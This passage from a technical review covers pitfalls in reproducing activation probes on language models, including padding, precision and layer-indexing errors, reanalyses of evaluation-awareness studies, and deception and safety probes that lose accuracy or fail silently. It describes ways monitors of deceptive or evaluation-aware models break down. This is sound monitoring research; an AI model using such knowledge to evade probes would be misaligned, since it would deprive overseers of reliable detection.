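and w′·x on the original activations equals w·x′ on the centred ones. The reverse conversion is generally impossible, since the centred activations no longer contain the mean that the original probe used.

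### Which activation a layer number refers to

A model with 32 blocks has 33 residual vectors per token: one before the first block and one after each block. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes a list called hidden_states that starts with the embedding output, so index 0 is the vector before any block has run. TransformerLens numbers the blocks from zero and distinguishes the vector entering a block from the one leaving it:

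| Blocks that have run | Hugging Face | TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | hidden_states[0] | input of block 0 |
| 1 | hidden_states[1] | output of block 0, or input of block 1 |
| 16 | hidden_states[16] | output of block 15, or input of block 16 |
| 32 | hidden_states[32], possibly normalised | output of block 31 |

A probe trained on hidden_states[16] and applied to the output of TransformerLens' block 16 reads activations from one block too late. This may do little harm in the middle of a model, because activations in neighbouring layers are often similar, but it can matter more near the start. In LLaMA-2-7B, massive activations appear abruptly at layer 2, so an error of one layer can determine whether the vector contains them.

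The last entry of `hidden_states` may be the raw residual vector or a normalised one, depending on the model. Hugging Face warns that it may not equal `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalise or otherwise process the final state before returning it. A sudden change in norm or probe performance at the last layer could therefore come from normalisation instead of the last block. Comparing the last entry with output captured directly from the last block shows whether the entry was normalised.

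The same name can refer to different activations in different architectures. In compatibility mode, the TransformerLens names for the inputs of the attention and MLP sublayers normally refer to the residual vector before normalisation. In OLMo 2 and other models that normalise after a sublayer, these names refer to the residual vector after attention. Stating how many blocks have run and whether the vector has been normalised avoids these ambiguities.

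### Choosing a scale and keeping it with the probe

Standardisation is a sensible default for probes trained by gradient descent or with a penalty on large weights, especially in models with massive activations. The means and standard deviations should come from the tokens the probe will read. If a probe reads only the last token but the statistics include the first, one extreme value per text can determine the scale of a dimension.

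For a difference of means, standardisation changes the direction itself. Converted back to raw activations, its weights are

w_j = (μ₊_j − μ₋_j) / σ_j²

so noisy dimensions count for less. This often helps, but the result is no longer the plain difference between the class averages, and a paper that reports cosines between directions has to state which version it used.

Normalising each token's vector to length one removes differences in length between tokens, so a text cannot score highly merely because its vector is long. It also brings the probe's input closer to what the next sublayer receives. But it discards any information in the length, and it does not balance the dimensions, so a massive activation still dominates the vector. To correct both the lengths and the dimensions, one can normalise each token first and then standardise the dimensions.

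Raw activations are appropriate for studying the values themselves, as in work on massive activations, or for applying a published direction computed from raw activations. They may also be sufficient for models whose dimensions have similar scales, such as the gated model in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In other cases, training a probe once on each version shows whether the choice matters.

Recomputing the means and standard deviations on new data, instead of saving them with the probe, can cause false alarms. Suppose a new batch contains only harmless requests, all of which would score well below a threshold of zero with the saved values. If the code recomputes the means on this batch, the average standardised activation becomes zero. For a probe with b = 0, the average score is also zero, and about half of the harmless requests may trigger an alarm. A batch with a single request is worse,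 because its standard deviation is zero in every dimension.

For a linear probe, the safest solution is to build the statistics into the weights with the equation from the Kim experiment. The saved probe then consists of d weights and one constant, and accepts raw activations. Normalisation by length cannot be built into the weights because the divisor differs for every token, so it must remain a separate step in the code.

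## Padding, batch size and numerical precision

Researchers usually run texts through a model in batches because a graphics processor (GPU) handles them much faster that way than one at a time. Shorter texts in a batch need padding, and code that mistakenly reads or averages the padding can change most of a probe's predictions. Batch size and number format also change the activations slightly even when the code is correct, but this has proved almost harmless for probes that use activations from the prompt.

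### Where the padding goes

A batch is a rectangular table of tokens, so every row must have the same length. The tokenizer fills up the shorter rows with padding tokens and returns an attention mask, which has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token. Suppose "Paris is in France." shares a batch with the sentence about Sydney:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
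| Long text | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Sydney | . |
| Short text, padded on the right | Paris | is | in | France | . | pad | pad |
| Its mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short text, padded on the left | pad | pad | Paris | is | in | France | . |
| Its mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Python, index −1 selects the last column. With left padding, this column holds the full stop of both sentences, but with right padding it holds the full stop of the long sentence and a padding token for the short one. The padding token comes after the sentence and can attend to it, so its activation may still contain some information about the sentence. A probe trained on such activations can beat chance, which makes the error hard to notice.

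If a text's average probe score includes padding tokens, it depends on the lengths of the other texts in the batch. Suppose the tokens of a five-token sentence have an average score of 2 and every padding token scores −1. With two padding tokens, the average is (10 − 2)/7, or 1.14. If the longest text in the batch has 100 tokens, the sentence gets 95 padding tokens and its average falls to −0.85. With a threshold of zero, the same sentence is classified as positive in the first batch and negative in the second.

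The default padding side can differ even within one library. According to Transformers' *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, tokenizers pad on the right by default, but the text-generation pipeline now switches to left padding for models that predict the next token. Code that reads index −1 may therefore work with the pipeline's tokenizer and fail with a newly loaded one.

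### How many predictions padding errors change

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, tested several reading rules on text classifiers built on BERT and GPT-2. The last step of such a classifier works like a probe, turning the activation at one position, or an average, into a label. Kasa and colleagues rearranged the batches around 64 texts and counted how many of the texts received a different label:

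| Rule | Changed labels |
|---|---|
| Find the correct token, or average only the real tokens (both models) | 0 of 64 |
| Always read the last column (BERT) | 3 of 64 |
| Average all columns, including padding (GPT-2) | 28 of 64 |
| Always read the first column, with padding moved from one side to the other (GPT-2) | 64 of 64 |

Left padding can also change the position numbers, even if the code reads the correct token. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token's embedding, based on the token's position number. In the table above, "Paris" is in column 0 with right padding and column 2 with left padding, and left padding to match a 100-token text in the same batch would move it to column 95. If the code uses the column as the position number, the model receives a different input in each case.

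Kasa and colleagues varied only the amount of padding. This changed 20.1% of the labels predicted by left-padded GPT-2 classifiers (35,591 of 176,778). It changed none of the 29,463 labels predicted by left-padded Qwen3 classifiers, because rotary position embeddings make attention depend on the distance between tokens, which padding does not alter. It also changed no labels for right-padded BERT classifiers.

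Numbering only the real tokens removes the problem. If m_t is the mask value in column t, the position number is

position_t = (m_0 + m_1 + … + m_t) − 1

The forum thread *Left padded transformer input with causal mask* includes a line of code for this. GPT-2 classifiers trained and tested with this rule changed none of 25,986 labels, but 5,769 labels changed when Kasa and colleagues restored the column numbers in the same models.

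Switching rules after training can cause a less obvious failure, in which the labels are stable but inaccurate. Fifteen fine-tuned GPT-2 classifiers had been trained with column numbers. After the switch, only one of their 29,463 labels still depended on the padding, but five of the classifiers now gave every text the same label. Stable labels therefore show that a pipeline is correct only if the probe's accuracy also holds up.

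The model must also receive the attention mask. Without it, tokens can attend to padding on their left as if it were text, and the hidden states may be incorrect, according to Hugging Face's *Troubleshoot*. In a causal model, padding on the right cannot affect the real tokens, because they never attend to later positions.

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, imitated a missing mask by placing up to 128 unmasked padding tokens before prompts in ten chat models. Activations shifted most in the two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models, and much less in the Gemma models. The refusal direction, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, shifted in much the same way. In most models, however, the two groups of prompts formed clusters almost as distinct as before. A probe trained and tested without the mask could therefore score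 well but fail on correctly masked activations.

### Why the batch size changes the numbers

Computers store most activations with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Each number in a layer's output is a sum of thousands of products. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a large batch gives every GPU core enough work, so one core can compute a whole sum. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores and add up the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

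PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) does not guarantee that a text's result in a batch will match its result alone bit for bit. Rerunning the same batch does not reveal any such difference, because the order of operations stays the same. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got identical results.

The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. The fraction bits determine how finely a format can distinguish numbers, and the exponent bits determine its range:

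| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Step between neighbouring numbers from 256 to 512 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00003 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 2 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258.

In these formats, the content of the other texts in the batch has no effect as long as the batch keeps its shape. But some programs that run models on 8-bit integers choose the rounding scale from the largest activations in the whole batch, so one text can change the rounding of another. Kasa and colleagues found that replacing the other texts in batches of 256 changed 3.65% of the labels from GPT-2 classifiers, and that using a fixed scale removed the effect.

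### Khatri's test of 768 probes

Khatri measured how rounding affects probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. All texts were 128 tokens long after padding, so batch size did not change the amount of padding. Khatri trained each of the 768 probes on activations computed at batch size 4 in one numerical format, then applied it unchanged to activations from batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 in float32, float16 and bfloat16.

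At the last prompt token, accuracy was identical in 74% of 1,392 comparisons. The largest change was 0.47 percentage points, a net difference of five reviews in a test set of 1,066. Of the individual classifications, 0.076% changed, or about one in 1,300.

Changing the batch size moved the activations about eight times as far in bfloat16 as in float16, which fits bfloat16 having three fewer fraction bits (2³ = 8). On Gemma-3-4B, changing the batch size moved the activations slightly further than switching from float32 to bfloat16 did (0.49% of their length compared with 0.44%). Someone who matches the format but not the batch size may therefore get no closer to the original activations. The changes had no consistent direction and grew little with depth.

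Probes on generated text were less stable:

| Token read | All verdicts that changed | Both runs wrote the same tokens | The runs wrote different tokens | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

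The fourth column includes every pair of runs that differed at any recorded token, even if they first differed after the token the probe read. By token 5, only 33% of these pairs had diverged. If verdicts changed at the usual 0.12% rate in the other pairs, they changed in about 11% of the pairs that had diverged, close to the 12.87% at token 20. Roughly one verdict in eight or nine changes once the texts differ, so the rate rises down the column mostly because more pairs have diverged by the later tokens.

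The number format affects how often a change in batch size alters the generated text. With a different batch size, 25% of the bfloat16 runs had a different token at position 20, compared with 3.6% in float16 and none in float32. If the text changes, a change in the probe's output may be correct. To compare probes on the same text, researchers can save the generated text and run it through the model again with fixed settings. Monitoring during generation leaves no time for this second run, but developers can use routines that keep the order of additions fixed for all batch sizes. In Kasa and colleagues' tests, these routines took about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long with large batches.

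### Why accuracy hides changed verdicts

Accuracy counts only the net effect of changed verdicts. For n texts with yes-or-no labels,

change in accuracy = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / n

share of changed verdicts = (wrong to right + right to wrong) / n

If 14 of 1,000 verdicts change from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points even though 2.5% of the verdicts changed. In Khatri's data, the share of changed verdicts was twice the change in accuracy at the prompt and nine times the change at token 20. Per-example agreement, which compares the two runs text by text, is therefore worth measuring.

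For rare alarms, even this share can mislead. Two monitors that each flag a random 1% of texts agree on about 98% of them, because both usually remain silent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two random monitors have a kappa of zero. Khatri's probes had a kappa of 0.999 at the prompt and 0.941 at generated token 20.

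### Which probes are still at risk

Khatri's results largely rule out batch size and number format as serious problems for linear probes and small neural networks that read the prompt, at least on tasks like these. But the batches were small, and production systems that process hundreds of texts per batch may use different routines. Khatri also trained each probe only once, so it is unclear how a change of 0.47 points compares with the effect of a different random starting point.

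On harder tasks, more texts score near the probe's threshold, where a small change in score can change the classification. The model's top choice for the next token often has a close runner-up, and a different batch size in bfloat16 changed that choice about 15 times as often as it changed the classifications from Khatri's probes at the prompt.

Uses that depend on exact scores are more sensitive to numerical precision. When Kasa and colleagues switched their classifiers from float32 to bfloat16, 3.1% of decisions at fixed thresholds changed, and 12.7% of the texts in the top 1% by score were replaced by others. These classifiers were trained from scratch and some were very small, so the figures may not apply to probes on large models. They do suggest that a monitor that sends its highest-scoring texts to a human reviewer needs a separate test of whether a change in precision alters which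 texts it sends.

### When the format cannot hold the activations

Gemma-3-4B fails completely in float16 because the format stores the model's largest massive activations as infinity. A normalisation step then divides infinity by infinity, which gives "not a number" (NaN), and every calculation that uses this result also gives NaN.

In Khatri's runs, all activations after blocks 17, 26 and 34 were NaN, and so were all next-token scores. The activations after block 3 were finite, but they were meaningless for generated tokens because the model had chosen those tokens from NaN scores. Checking only block 3 would have missed the failure. Khatri discarded 96 of the planned 864 probes because of the failure.

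Owen and colleagues ran all their Gemma 3 models in float32 for the same reason. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, found the problem in Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The problem mainly affects older GPUs such as the T4 and V100, which accelerate float16 but not bfloat16.

Activations can overflow when a script saves them, even if the model ran correctly. If the script computes them in bfloat16 and stores them in float16, any value above 65,504 becomes infinite. Calculating a vector's length in float16 can overflow at much smaller values, because the square of any number from 256 upwards is too large for the format. Converting the activations to float32 before calculating the length avoids this.

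NaN can also disable a monitor without causing an error. The comparison "score > threshold" is false when the score is NaN, so the monitor classifies the text as harmless.

### Checks before a large run

The attention mask should determine the position numbers, the readout position and the tokens in an average. The last real token is in the last column where the mask is 1, and the correct average is

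mean = (m_0 x_0 + m_1 x_1 + …) / (m_0 + m_1 + …)

Keeping the tokenizer's own mask is safer than rebuilding it by looking for padding ids. GPT-2 has no padding token, so many scripts pad with its end-of-text token. A mask rebuilt from the ids would then also exclude genuine end-of-text tokens.

Next, run about twenty texts of different lengths, once individually and once in a mixed batch, and compare the activations the probe will read:

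relative difference = |x_single − x_batch| / |x_single|

In Khatri's data, rounding typically produced differences of about 0.01 in bfloat16, 0.001 to 0.002 in float16 and below 0.000001 in float32. Reading a different token produced a difference near 1 in an early layer, so a difference above 0.1 in that layer is worth investigating. Small errors are easiest to see in float32.

The comparison should include several amounts of padding. *Bug Report* (atbolsh) describes a Gemma 4 prompt with images or audio for which exactly seven padding tokens on the left corrupted the output, while slightly more or fewer caused no problem.

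Finally, researchers should test both the activations and the next-token scores with torch.isfinite(), which detects infinity as well as NaN. The test should run before any code replaces invalid values with zeros. PyTorch's documentation recommends the same test before linear-algebra functions, which may crash or return invalid results without an error when given non-finite input.

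## Trying to reproduce a published probe score

Anyone who rebuilds a published probe has to make nearly all the choices described so far, and the published description rarely covers them all. Noël documented this problem while reanalysing two studies of evaluation awareness that disagree about the effect of model size. Noël reproduced most of the scores checked, but only after working out conventions that the papers did not fully state.

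### What the two studies claimed

Both studies build on a method from Jord Nguyen and colleagues' *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). The method uses about 200 questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with two possible answers labelled A and B. One answer fits an evaluation and the other fits ordinary use. The researcher adds each answer to the question in turn, then takes the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer, which gives one direction per layer. The researcher then uses a direction to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled "testing" and half "deployment", by averaging over each prompt's tokens.

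Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues applied this method to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025). They report that the score rises with model size as a power law in four families (Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1), and propose using the law to forecast the behaviour of larger models. They released their code and the scores for each layer. Heidari and colleagues cited the scaling claim in August 2026 as a reason to expect that evaluation awareness will not go away.

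In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models and found no such law. In Qwen2.5, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.756 to 0.586. Manek's main claim is that, in both families, the layer with the best AUROC was near the end of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest ones. Manek released the code, the direction vectors and the contrast questions.

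Across Manek's 11 models, the published AUROCs correlate with the logarithm of model size at about −0.55. The correlation weakens to about −0.20 without Llama-3.2-1B, which has the highest score, and Gemma-2-27B, which has the lowest.

### What the descriptions left open

Noël writes that the published descriptions leave four choices open: the layers, the token filter, truncation and line endings. That is too strong for Manek's paper, which does specify two of them:

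| Choice | Chaudhary and colleagues | Manek |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | every layer, without saying on which side of the block | every layer, at the entrance of the block |
| Token read to build the direction | not stated | the answer letter |
| Tokens averaged to score a prompt | no filter stated | all except BOS |
| Truncation of long prompts | not stated | not stated |
| Line endings | not stated | not stated |
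| Prompt format | the developers' default chat template | not stated; the released notebook contains two |

A clear description can also lead to the wrong score. Noël's standard filter drops whitespace tokens as well as the BOS token. If that was the filter that matched Manek's scores, a reader who averaged "all except BOS", as the paper says, would get different scores.

Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline, all consistent with the published description, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from each source. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other source and far more than the differences between models. It also affected how the models ranked, although the part of the variation that shifts every model's score equally leaves the ranking within a single study intact. The reliability of the comparison between models (at most 1)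 was 0.526 when the version stayed fixed and 0.041 when the result had to hold across versions. The 27.5% depends on which versions Noël wrote, so it does not carry over to other probes.

Windows line endings reversed one of Noël's headline results. They had remained in the prompts after a script saved the prompts to a spreadsheet file and reloaded them. Noël's code now checks that the task text is byte-for-byte identical in all conditions before it computes any score.

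### How close the rebuilt scores came

Noël had to match the token filter, the line endings and the absence of truncation. With these matched, the results for three of the four Qwen2.5 models came within 0.002 of Manek's published values. This reproduces only part of the method, because Noël scored the prompts with the direction vectors Manek had released.

The result for the fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, was off by 0.019. Its published distance from 0.5 is 0.190, and the released vector gave 0.210. When Noël also rebuilt the vector from the contrast questions, the score was 0.241 or 0.260. Without the released vectors, it would have been hard to tell whether such a gap came from building the vector or from applying it.

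### The score of a scrambled probe

A score of 0.190 means little without knowing what a meaningless direction would get. Noël calls this comparison value the label-permuted floor. Let a_i and b_i be the activations for the two answers to question i. The published direction is the average difference

d = (1/n) × sum over i of (a_i − b_i)

and a scrambled direction is

d(s) = (1/n) × sum over i of s_i · (a_i − b_i)

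where each s_i is +1 or −1 at random. The questions, the activations and the number of examples stay the same, but the direction no longer points consistently from ordinary use to evaluation. Noël scored 200 scrambled directions for each model in the same way as the real one. Their mean is the floor, and the distance of a published score from it is

z = (published score − floor) / standard deviation of the scrambled scores

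The floor is well above zero because the test prompts differ in wording and the score is the best across many layers. Random directions scored above chance for the same reasons. The random signs make d(s) shorter, but AUROC does not depend on the length of a direction.

Manek's notebook does not record which of its two prompt formats produced the published numbers. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a published score of 0.211, the format decides whether the score stands out from its floor:

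| Prompt format | Floor | z |
|---|---|---|
| System message | 0.148 | +2.07 |
| User's turn | 0.206 | +0.18 |

If the scrambled scores are roughly normally distributed, about 2% of them would reach the published score in the first format and about 43% in the second. The published score is therefore either fairly good evidence of evaluation awareness or indistinguishable from chance, depending on which format the original project used. Nobody outside the project can tell which, because the format wasn't recorded.

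One of the four Qwen2.5 models exceeded its floor by two standard deviations with the system message, and two others did so with the user's turn. The fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, scored below its floor in both formats (0.220 and 0.203).

The problem extends beyond this dataset. Noël ran the same kind of test on 11 combinations of model and concept, covering evaluation awareness and refusal, and only three cleared two standard deviations. For refusal, the AUROC was already close to 1.0, so a real direction had little room to beat a scrambled one.

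### The verdict on each claim

| Published claim | Result of the reanalysis | Noël's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise with model size (Chaudhary and colleagues) | correlation falls from +0.600 to +0.561 | survives |
| The best layer moves earlier in larger models (Manek) | the best layer shifts by 26% of the depth in a typical model, and by up to 83%, when the test items are resampled | cannot be determined |
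| Qwen2.5-7B has a score of 0.190 (Manek) | below the floor in both prompt formats | cannot be determined |
| The trend with size is positive (Chaudhary and colleagues) or negative (Manek) | the wrapper experiment produced both signs | effect of the wording |

The scaling result held up, but Noël tested it less strictly than Manek's scores. Picking the best layer could raise the scores of larger models more, because they have more layers to choose from. Noël estimated this increase at about 30% of a typical score. It hardly grew with model size, so subtracting it left the trend almost unchanged. Noël did not compare the scores with scrambled directions, which would have required running models with up to 70 billion parameters.

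Even the original correlation of +0.600 is a weak basis for forecasts. Model size accounts for 36% of the variance in the scores, and with 15 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.85. The paper also leaves unclear which models the figure covers, since it reports 15 but lists only ten outside the Qwen family.

The scaling pattern also looks more general than it is because the paper's main analysis excludes Qwen, partly for not fitting the pattern. The forum post *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open Weights* includes an abstract that names Qwen as one of two model families the researchers planned to study. The paper attributes the exclusion to Qwen's "anomalous awareness patterns" and reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data in training. Its appendix shows that Qwen's scores did not rise with model size.

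There is little evidence of contamination here, though it is a reasonable worry. Manek tested the benchmark directly and found that all 11 models predicted its text less accurately than text from a comparison set, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Noël objects that the two sets differ in format, so this comparison is confounded too. Noël also points out that contamination is a property of the model and should appear under any wrapper, whereas the small Qwen models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 wrappers.

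### What an early peak can mean

Manek's claim about depth depends on which layer has the highest AUROC, but the best layers have nearly equal scores. In Qwen2.5, the reported peak moved from 97% of the depth in the 3-billion-parameter model to 2% in the 14-billion-parameter model. This difference of about 95 percentage points is larger than any shift that resampling produced within a single model (at most 83 points). But both peak locations are uncertain, so it is unclear how much of the difference is real.

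The early peak is hard to interpret even if it is real. Manek reads the vector that enters each block and numbers the layers from one. A relative depth of 0.021 is then the first of the 48 layers in Qwen2.5-14B, where the activation is still the token's embedding and no block has run. Since the direction is built from the activations at the answer letters, at this layer it can only be a multiple of

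embedding of "A" − embedding of "B"

and a prompt's average score is a weighted count of the words in it. The model's best AUROC, 0.754, would then come from the wording of the test prompts and not from anything the model computed about them. Manek suggests that larger models may encode the evaluation context more abstractly and make it available from earlier layers. A peak before the first block cannot support that.

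### The unresolved score files

Two of the released score files have the layer and test-item axes swapped relative to the other files, and their layer counts don't match the models in their filenames. Using the files as they are reproduces the published figure, but swapping the axes back doesn't. Whether the published trend with model size is positive or negative depends on which version is right.

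Noël takes no position on this and based the argument about signs on new experiments instead of the released files. Noël contacted both groups about the discrepancy, but neither appears to have published a reply as of early December 2026. The other choices in the reanalysis could not settle the question, because only the researchers who saved the files know which orientation they intended.

Noël's own analysis had similar problems. To show that the trends were more than noise, Noël first required the sign of a trend to agree across halves of the test items at least 75% of the time, but it agreed only 70% of the time. Noël then switched to a criterion that only the strongest trends had to meet. They met it, but Noël dropped the criterion because it had been chosen after the results were known. The final version relies on the correlation between the slopes. After a test on new wrappers showed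 no clear benefit from ignoring the first and last layers, Noël also withdrew a recommendation to do so.

### A second rebuild found another hidden choice

An unsigned blog post, *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, describes an independent attempt to rebuild the method on Gemma 3 and identifies a difference missing from Noël's list. When building the direction, Nguyen and colleagues told the model to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment, but they left this instruction out when scoring the test prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues kept it in both steps.

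The post tried all four combinations. Using the instruction to build the direction usually had the larger effect, but the effect differed between models. It lowered the AUROC of the 1-billion-parameter model and substantially raised that of the 4-billion-parameter model, whose best layer also moved from the first to one near the end. A single instruction can therefore change both how AUROC varies with model size and which layer scores highest.

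Chaudhary and colleagues saw a related effect when they ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates. The default template gave a much higher score than the other two. They took this as a reason to use default templates, since the developers had optimised the model for its default. The result also means that a difference in scores between two model families could come from their templates.

### A deception probe and its threshold

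For some other probes, the cause of a discrepancy is easier to identify. The double BOS token in Attention Tracker and the extreme tokens in the protein-model study were plain preprocessing errors. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error later in the pipeline, in the threshold.

Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which averages its scores over the tokens of a response. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. The threshold for that rate should be the value that only 1% of harmless responses exceed with their average scores. The released code instead pooled the tokens of all responses and took the value that 1% of the tokens exceeded. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published result only by copying this step. With the corrected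 threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses on the role-playing dataset, down from 96%.

Pooling tokens across responses can make a threshold too low. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only ten of the 9,810 tokens score above 0, so the pooled threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is 0. But two of the 100 responses then trigger a false alarm, twice the intended rate. Keeping false alarms to 1% of responses requires a threshold of at least 3, and the probe would then miss a lie with an average score of 2.

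The activations and the ranking of the responses were the same in both cases, so AUROC would not have revealed the error. Even with the correction, the probe can still detect prompted lies. Its median balanced accuracy on them (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) was 0.84 across the 31 models tested. It dropped to near chance on models that Cooney and colleagues had fine-tuned to lie. Preprocessing does not explain that drop, since the method was the same and the models differed in how they came to lie.

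### A correction without a clean comparison

In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited their own earlier experiments on probes that predict whether a model will give an unsafe answer. The prompts that announced an evaluation contained item numbers that correlated with the labels. The same requests also appeared in both the training and test data. A probe could have scored well by relying on the item numbers or on requests repeated from the training data.

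In a new study, they fixed the numbering and kept each request on one side of the split. A probe on the last prompt token reached an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama and 0.889 to 0.938 on three other models. The best result in their earlier comparison of reading positions was 0.941, so the corrected results are not generally worse. However, the new study also used different probes, labels and chat formatting, so it is impossible to tell how much the numbering contributed. The exact mixture of datasets in the earlier experiments is no longer available, so nobody can rerun them with only the numbering changed.

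The new study gives some evidence that its probes detect more than individual words. On data from another source, probes for harmful requests had an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word frequencies.

### Reproductions that succeeded

Successful reproductions get less attention than failed ones, and papers often mention them only in passing. According to Khatri, Khatri and Chan (2026) reproduced safety probes across several model families and found that batch size barely affected the activations at the prompt. Such checks were needed because some published results covered only one model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, reported F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 83% to 99% for probes on three benchmarks of harmful content, but only for Llama-3.1-8B.

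Khatri also retrained every probe in the later study on numerical precision, using the stored activations and the same random seed. All 7,776 accuracies and F1 scores came out exactly the same, including those Khatri later excluded because of overflow. Khatri did not repeat the extraction of activations, which is where Noël's difficulties arose.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) rebuilt eight published probes for truth, lies and deception and tested them on models playing characters with false beliefs. It kept each paper's probe type and token-selection rule, so a failure is unlikely to come from reading the wrong position. The researchers treat the results mainly as a comparison of training data, but the token rules also differ between the probes, which could explain some of the differences in performance.

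### When the labels are the cause

A probe can also fail on new data even when its preprocessing is correct. *False Sense of Security* (2026) re-examined probes that had detected malicious requests well on familiar data but poorly on new data. Simple classifiers based on short word sequences did about as well as the probes. Further experiments traced the probes' success to trigger words and typical phrasings of instructions, so a different token position or scaling would not have fixed the probes.

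*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a stranger result, in which truth probes score below chance once a model starts to deceive. Suppose a probe learns only from cases where the model has instructions to answer truthfully. The true answer and the prescribed answer are then always the same, so the training labels cannot show which of the two the probe has learned. When the instructions call for a lie, the two answers are opposites, and

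AUROC for the true answer + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

In such cases, an AUROC of 0.1 for truth is the same result as an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. It does not mean that the model no longer represents what is true.

Retraining the probe for each condition can make this worse. With one version of the prompt, a retrained probe and an unchanged one both scored perfectly on held-out truthful cases, but on the same set of conflicting cases the retrained probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the unchanged probe's was 0.986. The study also found an apparent difference between models that learned to deceive through rewards and models that followed an instruction to deceive, but the difference did not replicate in other model families.

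## What to check and report so that others can replicate a probe

A few more lines in the original papers would have spared Noël most of the trial and error. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes similar trouble in repeating an experiment on how a language model plans ahead in poetry. The original study gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, and its figures were interactive instead of numeric, so the replicators had to reverse-engineer the settings. Probing researchers can prevent this by publishing a one-page record of their settings, a few control results and the files behind their scores.

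### A one-page record

This is a completed record for a fictional truth probe. The model, its token ids and the settings are all invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-8B-Instruct, revision 7c1e04b; 32 blocks, 4,096 dimensions |
| Software | Transformers 5.5.4, PyTorch 2.4.1; original weights, no folding or centring |
| Data | 600 facts, each with a true and a false statement; 400 facts for training, 100 for selection, 100 for testing |
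| Raw text | UTF-8, one-character line endings, no truncation |
| Template | chat template of the same revision; no system message; statement in the user's turn; ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Example | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." |
| Its token ids | 1, 5, 412, 3077, 281, 9150, 318, 20466, 13, 6, 7 |
| BOS tokens | one, at position 0 |
| Padding | left; attention mask supplied; position numbers count only real tokens |
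| Layer | residual stream after 16 of 32 blocks, not normalised |
| Readout | all tokens of the statement (positions 2 to 8 in the example) |
| Excluded tokens | BOS, template markers, padding; none because of their norm |
| Pooling | mean of the activations |
| Scaling | mean and standard deviation of each dimension over the 800 training statements, built into the released weights |
| Probe | logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights; threshold flags at most 5% of true statements in the selection set |
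| Chosen on the selection set | layer (8, 12, 16, 20 or 24) and penalty strength (three values) |
| Precision | bfloat16 for the model, float32 for saved activations and the probe |
| Batch size and hardware | 16, on one H100 |
| Seeds | 0 for the split and for all resampling |

The token ids are the most informative entry because they show the template, the BOS token and the spacing. Even a space can change the result, because "Spanish" with a space in front is a different token from "Spanish" without one. In a test reported in *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), the version with the space gave 0 hits out of 36 and the version without it gave 10. The ids also let a reader check the positions. Here, the average includes the full stop at position 8, which has extreme activations in some models.

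The software entry matters even to people who reuse a finished probe. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) covers probes that halt a model's response during an attack. The original probe weights for Mistral-7B had halted 82% of the attacks, but they halted only 12% in the researchers' current software environment. A probe retrained there halted 80%. Retraining fixed the problem but didn't show whether the activations had changed or the saved file was wrong. A stored activation vector would help distinguish these causes, because anyone can extract the same vector again and compare.

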